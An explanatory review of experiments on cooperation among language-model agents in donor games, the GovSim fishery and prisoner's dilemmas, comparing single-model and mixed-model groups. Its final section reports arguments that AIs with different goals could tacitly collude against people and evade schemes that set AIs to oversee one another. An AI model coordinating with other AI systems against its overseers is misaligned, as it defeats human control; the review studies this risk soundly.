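# Cooperation in mixed-model and single-model populations of language-model agents

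## The games, the two kinds of population and the comparison between them

Researchers study cooperation among AI agents by having language models play games with one another. In many of these games, each player gains by taking more than its share, but everyone loses if all of them do so. Most experiments use copies of a single model for all the players. In ordinary use, however, agents will act for many different people and firms and will often run on models from different developers. Do agents from several developers cooperate less well on a shared task or resource than copies of one model would?

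### Agents and social dilemmas

A language model on its own keeps no memory from one call to the next, so an experimenter who wants it to play a game has to put the rules, what has happened so far and a request for a move into each prompt, the text that the model receives. A program then picks the move out of the reply, updates the game and sends the next prompt. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses agents of this basic kind. Six players pay into a shared pool over ten rounds, and in each round every player receives the rules, the full history of everybody's payments and a request for its next payment.

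Other experiments add more components around the model. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) ask each agent to write a one-sentence strategy before play starts and repeat that sentence in the prompt for every decision. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) give their agents a store of memories, a step for drawing conclusions from them and a group conversation. An agent's behaviour depends on both the model and the surrounding text, so two studies that use the same model with different prompts are, strictly speaking, testing different agents.

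The games are social dilemmas, in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do in that round, yet all are better off if all cooperate than if none do. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI assistant that could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, let its user choose later, and cancel the rest. The user would gain a little flexibility, but if every assistant did the same, nobody could find a table.

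### The donor game

The donor game isolates one form of cooperation, giving up one's own resources to help a stranger. In Vallinder and Hughes's version, twelve agents start with 10 units each and play for 12 rounds. Each round, a program pairs every donor with a recipient. The donor decides how many units to give up, and the recipient receives twice that number. Agents switch roles every round. They do not know how many rounds there will be, which keeps them from planning to stop giving just before the end.

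Vallinder and Hughes designed the pairings so that an agent cannot repay a partner directly, but a gift can still benefit the giver through reputation. The donor sees what share the recipient gave away of its own holdings the last time it was a donor, what that earlier partner had given in the round before, and so on, up to three rounds back. This information makes indirect reciprocity possible, in which agents help strangers who have a good record.

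Theory gives a rough idea of when that can work. In the textbook version, a donor either gives up *c* to provide a benefit *b* or does nothing. Helping only those with a good record holds up against free riders if *q* × *b* > *c*, where *q* is the chance that the donor knows the record. With gifts doubled, *b* is twice *c*, so donors need to know the record more than half of the time. In this experiment they see at least the recipient's last gift in every round after the first. An agent that refused to help a free rider looks like a free rider if donors see only its last move, but the longer trace lets them look one step further back and tell the two apart.

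The group does best if every donor gives away everything it has. In round 1, the six donors fall from 10 units to 0 and the six recipients rise from 10 to 30, so the average holding is 15. In round 2, the agents with 30 units become the donors and give it all away. Their partners rise from 0 to 60, and the average is 30. In every round after the first, the donors start with all of the group's wealth, so the average doubles. It reaches 15 × 2¹¹ = 30,720 after round 12. If nobody gives anything, the average stays at 10.

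Even in the perfectly generous group, half of the agents would finish with 61,440 units and half with nothing, depending on who received last. Vallinder and Hughes therefore play the game twice in each generation, so that every agent is a final-round recipient once, and rank the agents by their average over the two runs. The top six survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores and write their own, and the game starts again, for ten generations in all. Vallinder and Hughes report the average final holding, which differed widely among the three models they tested.

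### The GovSim fishery

GovSim, a simulation built by Piatti and colleagues, is a common-pool resource game in which players harvest from a shared stock that regrows only if they leave enough of it. Five agents fish a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. At the start of each month, every agent privately chooses a catch. The program removes all the catches at once and then makes them public, and the agents talk. At the end of the month the remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses permanently. A run lasts at most 12 months. Each agent's prompt sets the goal of optimising its income over many months.

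If the lake holds *h* tons and the group takes *x*, the remaining fish double, so next month's stock is 2 × (*h* − *x*). The stock doesn't shrink as long as the group takes no more than half of it. A full lake holds 100 tons, so the group can take 50 tons a month, or 10 per agent, and the remaining 50 will double back to 100. Each agent then gets 120 tons over the year. If each agent instead takes 20 tons in the first month, the group empties the lake and each agent ends the run with 20 tons.

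The dilemma lies between these two cases. Suppose four agents take 10 tons each and the fifth takes 20. The lake drops to 40 tons and recovers only to 80. If each agent then takes 6 tons the next month, the remaining 50 double and the lake is full again. Over the two months, the fifth agent catches 26 tons and the others catch 16 each, whereas all five would have caught 20 each if the fifth had shown restraint. The fifth agent gains 6 tons, and the other four lose 16 between them. The rules don't prevent it from doing this again, and the others can respond only by overfishing in return or persuading it to stop.

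### Single-model and mixed populations

In a single-model population, every agent runs on the same language model, while a mixed population uses two or more models. Copies of one model can still act differently, because each receives its own prompt and the sampling of words involves some chance. Vallinder and Hughes rely on this randomness to get twelve different strategies from one model. The models in a mixed population can come from the same developer, such as a large and a small model from one company.

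The donor game and GovSim studies filled their groups with one model at a time. Vallinder and Hughes list this as a limitation of their work and expect mixed populations to be far more likely in practice.

Huynh and colleagues stress a second reason to use mixed groups. In self-play, where copies of one model hold every seat, an agent that weighs the stakes and responds to its partners can make the same moves as an agent that follows a fixed rule. For example, five copies of a model that always catches 10 tons seem to conserve the fish when the lake starts full. If the lake starts at 60 tons, they take 50, the remaining 10 grow back to 20, and they empty the lake in the second month. Their good record in self-play came from a rule that happened to suit the starting conditions. A partner from another model changes the conditions, which helps show whether an agent is following a fixed rule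 or responding to its situation.

### The matched baseline

To say that mixing harms or helps cooperation, one needs a score to compare the mixed group with. The most natural candidate is the matched baseline, the average of the members' single-model scores, weighted by how many seats each model holds in the mix:

B = (k₁ / n) × S₁ + (k₂ / n) × S₂ + …

Here *n* is the number of seats in the group, k₁ is the number that the first model holds, and S₁ is the average score per agent when that model fills all *n* seats under the same rules. If model X averages 100 per agent in a single-model group and model Y averages 50, the matched baseline for a group with three X seats and two Y seats is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 50 = 80. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison between mixed teams in a survival and crafting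 game and single-model teams of their members.

Other studies compare a mix with its best member's own group. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports that, on formal-logic questions, a mixture of models beat the best single model by as much as 14.28 percentage points with eight agents. This test is stricter than the matched baseline, because a weighted average can't exceed its largest term, but it is also easier to misread when the mix falls short. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) reports that o3, a strong OpenAI model, did worse at solving mazes with a weaker partner than with a copy of itself. That result doesn't show whether the pair did worse than the average of the two models' own pairs. Almost any sensible mix looks like an improvement when compared with its worst member's own group. In the example above, a mixed group that scores 85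 falls below its best member's group (100), beats its worst member's group (50) and slightly beats the matched baseline (80).

The right baseline depends on the decision. Someone who can choose one model for every agent should compare the mix with the best single-model group. When several developers' models are already in use and nobody can replace them all, the matched baseline seems better, because it keeps the same models and changes only whether they play together.

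The matched baseline has a weakness in games with thresholds, such as the fishery. Suppose one model always takes 10 tons a month and another always takes 20, whatever the other agents do. In single-model groups, the first earns 120 per agent and the second 20, so a group with four agents of the first model and one of the second has a matched baseline of (4 × 120 + 20) / 5 = 100. This mixed group takes 60 tons in the first month, and the lake recovers to 80. It takes 60 again, and the lake recovers to 40. In the third month it tries to take 60 and gets the last 40. The group has caught 160 tons, or 32 per agent, against a baseline of 100, though no agent changed its behavior in response to the others. The shortfall comes entirely from one heavy user pushing the lake past the point of recovery.

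A score below the matched baseline could therefore mean that agents cooperate less with unfamiliar partners, or that their fixed habits combine badly. Distinguishing these explanations requires looking at individual moves. A group average also doesn't show which agents gained. In the imaginary lake, the heavy user catches at least 40 tons, twice what it would catch among copies of itself, while each of its partners ends with at most 30.

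### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify failures in groups of AI agents by what the agents want and by what people want from them. Miscoordination is a failure among agents that share a goal. In their example, researchers gave one version of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, extra training on American driving rules and another version extra training on Indian ones. Drivers make way for an emergency vehicle by moving to the right under the American rules and to the left under the Indian rules. Both versions were meant to clear a path, but together they failed in 31 of 40 simulations, whereas the model without the extra training failed in 2 of 40.

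Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents whose goals differ but overlap. Hammond and colleagues include any outcome that could be made better for some of these agents without making another worse off. By this definition, an empty lake in GovSim counts as conflict even if nobody made threats and the fishers emptied it through bad arithmetic rather than greed. A donor game in which everyone keeps their 10 units also counts as conflict.

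Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, usually at the expense of a third party. The standard case is sellers who together keep prices above the competitive level. The restraint that keeps a lake full would make buyers pay too much if sellers practised it. Vallinder and Hughes therefore leave open the problem of how to build agents that cooperate when it benefits society and refuse to collude against it.

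The collusion-versus-conflict tradeoff is the claim that diversity among AIs makes them less likely to act together against people but more likely to conflict with each other. On this view, copies of one model would find it easier to act together than AIs from many developers would, whether for good or harmful ends.

People who write about AI risk have given more attention to the first half of the claim. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) singles out instances of the same system as likely colluders, because they would be built with the same goals. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends mixing models from different developers, arguing that agents built on one model tend to settle on the same unspoken arrangement. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) describes a proposal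 for competing AI systems that correct one another. The driving experiment offers some support for the second half, but it is only partly relevant. The two models had the same goal and lacked a common convention, which a few words exchanged in advance might have supplied. Cooperation is harder for agents with different goals, and the donor game and the fishery are closer to that situation.

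## What populations of a single model do

Single-model groups cooperate to very different degrees depending on the model. Two groups running on the same model under the same rules can also reach very different levels of cooperation.

### Same model, same rules, different outcomes

In 2024 Vallinder and Hughes ran their donor game with Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, Gemini 1.5 Flash from Google and GPT-4o from OpenAI. The developers have since replaced all three models. Each model was tested in five runs, with all twelve agents using that model and ten generations of selection per run. The prompts and rules were the same in every run, so a model's five runs differed only because its words were sampled at random.

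Only the Claude groups grew more cooperative on average. In each model's best run, the share of their holdings that agents gave away rose by 4.35% per generation for Claude and 1.23% for Gemini, and fell by 1.65% for GPT-4o. Cooperation fell in all five GPT-4o runs. In several Gemini runs, it rose for a few generations and then collapsed.

Cooperation took hold in only three of Claude's five runs. In the first generation of those three, agents gave away 50%, 53% and 54% of their holdings on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes infer that there may be a threshold of initial generosity below which a group's members are bound to end up refusing to give to one another.

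The agents' strategies may explain how such a threshold could arise. One first-generation Claude agent planned to give 40% in round 1 and then the average of the gifts it could see in the recipient's record, kept between 10% and 70%. Such an agent gives roughly what others have been giving, so low giving at the start tends to persist. By the tenth generation, a Claude agent opened with 62% and then gave a weighted average of the gifts it saw plus 19 percentage points, up to 89%. If most of the group adds a bonus like that, giving rises from round to round. In the GPT-4o example, the opening gift fell from 20% in the first generation to 6% in the tenth.

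Small differences in giving also lead to large differences in final holdings, because every gift doubles. If all donors always give 45% of what they hold, the average holding after twelve rounds is about 259 units. At 50% it is about 394, and at 75% about 3,480. The final holdings that Vallinder and Hughes plot therefore exaggerate the differences between groups in how much their agents gave.

The evidence for the threshold is thin. Even if opening generosity had no effect, the three successful runs would be the three most generous starters one time in ten. Nobody tested the threshold directly by setting the opening level. Gemini's best run also started almost as generously as Claude's and achieved much less, so a threshold can't fully explain the results. Vallinder and Hughes consider two other explanations. Claude agents may have been better at withholding gifts from free riders, although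 the effect looks weak in their data. New Claude agents also tended to write more generous strategies than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents wrote stingier ones.

Multiplying gifts by 1.5 or by 3 did not change the pattern across the three models. Showing donors only the recipient's last gift instead of the longer trace weakened Claude's improvement and removed Gemini's. Cooperation in these groups seems to have needed some information about how the recipient's own partners had behaved.

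In another version, a donor could spend units of its own to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Gemini agents punished in 14.29% of encounters, GPT-4o agents in 1.65% and Claude agents in 0.06%. Gemini's average holdings fell sharply, as expected when the group loses three units for each one spent on punishment. GPT-4o's barely changed, and Claude's rose. Vallinder and Hughes conclude that Claude can make use of punishment. But if these percentages cover all five runs, which contain 7,200 encounters, Claude agents punished about four times, too few to have disciplined many free riders. Claude's gain may have come from the prompt, which warned donors that others might punish them, or from chance, since Claude's runs varied widely with and without punishment.

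Because each of these groups contained only one model, the runs can't show whether a few Claude agents would raise cooperation in a GPT-4o group or become less cooperative along with it.

### Why most early groups emptied the lake

Piatti and colleagues found a similar spread in the original GovSim experiments, also from 2024. They tested fifteen models on the fishery and on two scenarios with the same arithmetic, a shared pasture and a river that factories pollute. Each model played each scenario five times, for a total of 15 runs per model. GPT-4o groups kept the resource going for all twelve months in 8 runs, Claude 3 Opus in 7, GPT-4-turbo in 6, Alibaba's Qwen-110B in 3 and GPT-4 in 1. No other model in the main comparison did so in any run. The groups did better in the fishery than in the other two scenarios.

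Many of the failures came in the first month. Groups of Mistral-7B, Claude 3 Haiku, and Meta's Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B used up the whole stock that month, ending with exactly 20 units per agent, the stock divided by five. No model sustained the resource in every run.

Piatti and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to poor foresight. They gave each model sets of 150 questions on separate skills, such as working out how much the group could take without shrinking the stock. When choosing a harvest with no group to talk to, even the best model chose a sustainable amount only about 30% of the time. Scores on this test tracked survival time closely across models (an R² of 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect fit). But more capable models do better on most tests, so the correlation doesn't establish that this skill caused the longer survival.

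An intervention by Piatti and colleagues gives somewhat better evidence. They added one sentence to each agent's memory, stating that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink the next month. Groups then survived four months longer on average. They present this as a form of moral reasoning, in which one asks what would happen if everybody did the same. However, the sentence also gave the agents the sustainable amount, so they no longer had to do a calculation that many of them got wrong. The gain fits the claim that the agents lacked foresight, but it is weaker evidence about whether they had become more considerate.

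Among the four models that survived in more than 10% of runs, agents overused the resource by 22% more when they couldn't talk. In most conversations, the agents agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable one. GPT-4-turbo tended to propose lower limits than necessary.

Piatti and colleagues also tested a disruption within a single-model population. Four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a routine, and then a fifth GPT-4o agent joined with instructions to maximise its own profit and not care about the others. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and the average catch from 66 to 34.8 units. In some runs, the group persuaded the newcomer to harvest less.

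### Does the developer predict cooperation?

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 newer models from seven developers on 38 standard games. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the players knew that in advance.

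Sixteen of the models, mainly the cheaper ones, played each other, copies of themselves and simple programmed opponents, with five trials per combination. The other nine, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, played only the programmed opponents, once per combination.

Cooperation rates ran from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. These rates cover ten games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and six others such as paying into a shared pool, although the paper's opening chart labels them as prisoner's dilemma rates. Skill varied much less. For example, all 25 models scored between 0.62 and 0.85 on coordination games. Affonso concludes that models have become similar in strategic competence but diverged in their willingness to cooperate.

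The models at the two ends of that range were in different parts of the study, so they faced different opponents. A model that copies its partner's last move will look more cooperative against cooperative partners. Among the sixteen models that faced the same opponents, the range is narrower but still wide, from 1.5% to 56.8% (Google's Gemini 3 Flash).

Affonso calls the developer the dominant predictor of cooperation. This holds up best for Anthropic's four larger models, whose cooperation rates all fall between 69.0% and 71.5%, but its two smaller Haiku models are at about 40%. OpenAI's models range from 1.5% to 53.7% and Google's from 8.3% to 56.8%, with similar averages of 28.3% and 32.2%, so a partner could predict rather little from knowing only that an agent runs on an OpenAI or Google model. Affonso presents these comparisons as descriptions, not formal tests, because there are at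 most eight models per developer. The model version seems to matter about as much as the developer. OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini, while Google's Flash line rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over four releases.

In a second comparison, models write whole strategies instead of choosing single moves. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) developed this method in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*. They had a model write 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and turned these into programs. Each of twelve agents has one of the three attitudes and draws a random strategy of that type for every match of 1,000 rounds. After all agents have played each other, the simulation copies one agent, with high earners more likely to be chosen, and deletes another at random. The matches and replacements repeat until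 every agent has the same attitude.

Willis and colleagues used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) extended the comparison to four newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each population used strategies from only one model, and each condition was simulated 500 times. When the three attitudes started with four agents each, the cooperative one won most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt style. The payoffs explain this result. With a direct prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies earned little more than 1 point per round against any opponent, while its cooperative strategies earned 3 with each other.

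A harder test starts with eight aggressive agents out of twelve. If attitude made no difference to earnings, the aggressive type would end up as the only type in 67% of simulations. Zúñiga Bolívar used three prompt styles: a direct request, a story that avoids the language of game theory, and a direct request followed by the model criticising and rewriting its own strategy. The table gives the percentage of simulations that ended with only aggressive agents.

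| Model | Direct request | Story | Self-revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 32 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24 | 65 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36 | 60 | 62 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22 | 46 | 28 |

Zúñiga Bolívar describes the developer as the strongest correlate of these outcomes and contrasts Gemini 2.5 Flash at 65% with Claude at 12%, but those figures come from different prompt styles. With the same prompt, Gemini is at 24% and Claude at 12%, or Gemini is at 65% and Claude at 32%. The four models range from 32% to 53% when averaged over prompts, while the prompts range from about 24% to 51% when averaged over models, a slightly wider spread. Prompt wording appears to matter at least as much as the developer here.

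Random errors hurt cooperation for every model. When the simulation flipped 10% of moves, aggressive takeovers became more common in all twelve combinations that started with equal numbers, and takeovers reached 52–77% when the population started with an aggressive majority. The comparison between developers is also confounded, because Willis and colleagues had GPT-4o write the code for every strategy, while Zúñiga Bolívar had each developer's model write its own. A poorly coded strategy could therefore be mistaken for an uncooperative one, as Zúñiga Bolívar acknowledges.

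The rankings don't carry over well from one study to the next. OpenAI's GPT-4o did worst in the donor game, and Affonso's least cooperative models also came from OpenAI, but its GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of Zúñiga Bolívar's four models. Zúñiga Bolívar cites a tournament by Payne and Alloui-Cros that also found Google's models aggressive and OpenAI's cooperative. The paper also cites a later study by Willis and colleagues, with hundreds of agents, in which newer models led to worse outcomes for the group, whereas cooperation persisted across model generations in Zúñiga Bolívar's groups of twelve.

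### Does reasoning make models less cooperative?

Some of the differences might come from how a model reaches its answers. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before replying. The models played a public goods game, in which players contribute to a pool that benefits everyone.

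Seven copies of one model played for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose one of two groups, received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute to the group's pool. The game multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members. If all seven chose the same group, each token contributed returned about 0.23 tokens to the agent that contributed it and 1.6 to the group as a whole. Only one group let its members spend tokens afterwards to reward or punish each other. The agents couldn't talk.

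All four ordinary models avoided free-riding, which Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues define as contributing 5 tokens or fewer. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, slightly more than the 18.3 that people contributed in an earlier experiment with the same design. OpenAI's reasoning models free-rode much more often, in 69% of cases for o1-mini and 51% for o1-preview. One o1-mini agent wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff".

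The third reasoning model, o3-mini, complicates this result. Users can set how much it reasons, which allows a comparison within one model. Free-riding was 7% at the low setting, 0% at medium and 30% at high, but average payments rose with each step, from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens. At the low and medium settings the agents mostly stuck to about 10 tokens whatever happened, and at the high setting they swung between paying a lot and paying almost nothing. The figures for o1-preview and high-setting o3-mini come from a single run each, while the other models had five. The paper's title is broader than these results support. The clearest case is o1-mini, and all the reasoning models came from one developer.

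Affonso's later data include three pairs of models with and without extended reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without it and 39.3% with it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% without it and 26.5% with it. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 cooperated 36.6% of the time, compared with 31.0% for its ordinary model V3. Extended reasoning did not consistently reduce cooperation in these pairs, so the free-riding in the o1 models may have come from how OpenAI trained them.

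### When these habits meet

If single-model groups differ this much, a mixed group will combine agents with different habits. Affonso's round-by-round figures show some of these habits. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5% after its partner had defected. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated in either case. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B cooperated somewhat more often after a defection than after cooperation. Gemini 3 Pro still cooperated 54% of the time in round 9, then defected every time in round 10, when its partner could no longer retaliate.

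Such habits can push a pair of players below the matched baseline, as with the one heavy user at the lake. For example, one agent might cooperate first and then copy its partner's last move, while another always defects. Over ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, two copies of the first agent earn 30 points each and two copies of the second earn 10 each, so the baseline for a mixed pair is the average, 20. When the two agents play each other, the copying agent earns 9 and the defector 14, an average of 11.5. Something like this may explain why most of the sixteen models Affonso paired with each other cooperated with other models about as often as with copies of themselves, or less often.

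By the same reasoning, a mix can also do better than its baseline. Suppose four overcautious agents in the fishery always take 8 tons a month and one agent always takes 18. Five cautious agents would catch 96 tons each over the year and leave fish unused. Five heavy users would catch only 22 tons each before emptying the lake in the second month. The baseline for the mix is therefore about 81 tons per agent. But the mixed group takes exactly 50 tons a month, so the lake refills every time and the average catch is 120 tons, the most the lake allows. The heavy user catches 216 of the 600 tons, and the other four still catch 96 tons each. Both calculations assume that agents keep their habits when their partners change.

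## Four views on mixing models

Single-model experiments show how models' behavior differs, but not what happens when different models interact. Researchers and writers on AI risk have offered four answers. Few of them set out to defend a general position on mixing models, and some were writing about other kinds of AI, so the people named below hold the core argument of a view but not always every part of it.

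### Mixing weakens cooperation

Agents can cooperate only if they roughly agree on what counts as cooperating. Copies of one model follow the same conventions in a game, interpret another agent's record in much the same way and expect the same split of the gains. Models from different developers may differ in all three respects. On this view, mixing models reduces cooperation even if each model cooperates well with its own copies.

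Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, made this argument about agents that learn by trial and error. They imagine two companies that train negotiating systems separately and then have them negotiate with each other. In many real situations, both sides prefer any of several deals to no deal but disagree about which is best. This difficulty does not appear in the prisoner's dilemma, which has one obvious cooperative move.

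One of their games has only two moves, B and S. If both players choose B, the first gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose S, each gets 2. If they choose differently, both get nothing. A company that wants the largest total will train its agent to play B, because 4 + 1 is more than 2 + 2. A company that cares most about the worse-off player will train its agent to play S. Two B agents average 2.5 and two S agents average 2, so the matched baseline for a mixed pair is 2.25. If each agent plays the move it was trained to play, the mixed pair gets 0.

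Punishment can make this worse, because an agent that punishes any departure from what it considers fair will punish a partner pursuing a different fair outcome. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) adds that this can happen even when every agent knows everyone's payoffs. Stastny and colleagues found that agents able to switch between standards of fairness cooperated more. But an agent that accepts other standards is also easier to exploit.

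A similar disagreement can arise over reputations in the donor game. *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* defines the four rules for judging a donor that researchers of indirect reciprocity mostly consider. Under all four, a donor who helps a recipient with a good reputation gets a good reputation, and a donor who refuses gets a bad one. The rules differ on how to judge a donor when the recipient has a bad reputation.

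| Rule | Helping a bad recipient is | Refusing a bad recipient is |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | good | bad |
| Simple Standing | good | good |
| Stern Judging | bad | good |
| Shunning | bad | bad |

Suppose model P's agents use Scoring and model Q's agents use Simple Standing. All of them help recipients they consider good and refuse the rest, and all of them can see the whole record. A P agent therefore refuses anyone who withheld help the last time. A Q agent excuses withholding from a known free rider. Now put a free rider in the group:

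1. Agent Q1 meets the free rider and refuses to help. The other Q agents still consider Q1 good.
2. Agent P1 meets Q1. Q1 withheld help, so P1 refuses.
3. Agent Q2 meets P1. P1 refused Q1, which Q2 considers good, so Q2 refuses.
4. Agent P2 meets Q2. Q2 withheld help, so P2 refuses.

The next Q agent to meet P2 will also refuse. The free rider no longer matters. Every agent has followed its own rule correctly but looks like a free rider to the other side.

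This shows how a feud starts, but not that mixing causes it. A group of only P agents does even worse, because whoever refuses the free rider is refused next, then whoever refused that agent is refused, and so on without end. In a group of only Q agents, everyone approves of the first refusal, so no others follow. In a large group with equal numbers of P and Q agents and random pairings, the first refusal leads to two more on average, so the mixed group does better than P agents alone and worse than Q agents alone.

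The argument is stronger when each rule works well on its own. Suppose the P agents use Stern Judging instead, and someone helps a free rider by mistake. Among Q agents, the mistake has no consequences because they approve of all help. Among P agents, the next donor refuses to help the agent that made the mistake, everyone approves of the refusal, and no further refusals follow.

In a half-and-half group, the two sides now disagree about the helper. Let *a* be the expected number of refusals still to come when the next recipient is one that P agents condemn and Q agents approve of, and let *b* be the number when it is the other way round. In the first case, half of the time the donor is a P agent, which refuses and so earns the Q agents' condemnation. Otherwise a Q agent helps, and the P agents condemn it for that. In the second case, half of the time a P agent helps and the dispute ends.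 Otherwise a Q agent refuses, and the P agents condemn it. This gives:

*a* = ½(1 + *b*) + ½*a*

*b* = ½(1 + *a*)

The solution is *a* = 3 and *b* = 2. One mistake leads to three refusals on average in the mixed group, compared with one in a group of only P agents and none in a group of only Q agents.

Theorists know this kind of cascade well. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* describes how disagreements spread, because people who disagree about one person also judge all later dealings with that person differently. According to *Indirect reciprocity with Bayesian reasoning and biases*, wrongful punishment can then set off a run of bad reputations that ends in defection. However, both papers trace disagreements to errors or to differences in what individuals see, which can arise even if everyone uses the same rule, so copies of one model can disagree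 too.

Some evidence suggests that language models judge by different rules. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, gave 21 models 43,200 short descriptions of someone helping or refusing to help another person, and asked whether the first person deserved a good or a bad reputation. Nearly all models agreed when the recipient had a good reputation, but they disagreed when the recipient had a bad one. Most fell between the Scoring and Simple Standing rules. Claude 3.5 Haiku was close to Scoring, and Llama 3.3 70B was the only model close to Stern Judging.

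Pires and colleagues also simulated populations of simple players that adapt their strategies, using one model's rule to assign everyone's reputation. Llama 3.3's rule produced the most cooperation when all players agreed on each other's reputations. When each player formed its own opinion, cooperation under that rule fell almost to zero, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's rule still produced a moderate amount. Cooperation may therefore fall the most under the strictest rules when players disagree about reputations, though none of these simulations put two models' rules in one population.

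### What matters is which models are in the group

The same data also support the composition view, which holds that mixing has no effect of its own. On this view, how well a group does depends on its members' habits and how many seats each model holds. Pires and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from the same developer, use very different rules, while many models from different developers use similar ones. A group of models from five developers might therefore have no feuds, while a group of the two Claude models might have many.

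Huynh and colleagues take roughly this approach. They treat each model as a strategy in an empirical game, whose payoffs they measure by running the agents together. They can then see which models earn more in a given mix and so would spread under selection. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) ran nine openly available models in the same prisoner's dilemma on a network of 625 agents. The models reached markedly different levels of cooperation, and altered versions of a model behaved differently from the original. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues warn against treating models as interchangeable.

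A cooperative model can also change what the other agents do. Suppose six agents decide each round whether to pay into a shared pool. Four run on a model that starts by paying nothing and then pays whenever at least two others paid in the round before. The other two run on a model that always pays. Two agents pay in round 1, and all six pay from round 2 on. Six copies of the first model would never pay and six copies of the second always would, so the baseline for this mix is 33% of agents paying. If only one agent always pays, the other five never see two payers, and the rate stays at one in six, which is the baseline for that mix.

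Vallinder reasoned similarly about the donor game in an interview for Cognitive Revolution's *Claude Cooperates! Exploring Cultural Evolution in LLM Societies*. He guessed that one or two GPT-4o agents in a cooperative Claude group would lower the average slightly but wouldn't thrive, because the many Claude agents give only to those who have given. He had not tested this, but he had run an equal mix of Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o, which did only slightly better than GPT-4o alone. His guess could be consistent with that result if the proportion of each model matters as much as it does on the composition view.

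This view's weakness is that it can explain almost any result afterwards. Whether a mixed group does well or badly, the result can be attributed to some member's habits. To be useful, the view has to predict a mixed group's score from how its members behave elsewhere.

### Mixing does little to stop AIs from combining

The third argument is that agents don't have to be identical to collude tacitly. Each needs only a good guess about what the others will do, and models from different developers may be similar enough to make one.

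*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, on one leaderboard's data, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different developers and had different architectures. If the pattern continues, using models from several developers will provide less diversity as the models improve.

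*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggests overlapping training text, similar training on human feedback and a shared basic architecture as causes. But the correlations may overstate how alike the models are, because each error is the forecast minus the actual outcome, which is the same for every model. Two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors even if they had nothing else in common.

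Models that make similar mistakes also don't necessarily behave alike. Affonso's 25 models had similar skill at games but differed widely in how often they cooperated. Agents that know what a partner is likely to do may still not cooperate.

Differences between agents might even help them collude. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a larger model set a high price and a smaller one followed, so the prices ended up close to those of two equal models. Economic theory also holds that unequal sellers can sometimes settle on a leader more easily than equal ones. The same paper reports that differences in patience disrupted collusion, so the effect depends on how the agents differ.

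The most far-reaching version of the argument concerns AIs much more capable than those in these games. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, a forum post, compares them to two criminals who know each other well enough to give matching alibis without discussing them first. In the same way, AIs with different goals might each join a plan against people because each expects the others to do so, without ever exchanging a message. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book that warns of human extinction, likewise rejects plans to keep AIs safe by setting them against each other, on the grounds that they could easily collude.

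Others recommend diversity for this purpose. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, from January 2026, proposes mixing agents from different developers and regularly adding new agents that haven't learned the existing arrangement, much as a new company can break up a cartel. The researchers at King's College London propose AI systems that correct one another because, they claim, perfect alignment is mathematically impossible.

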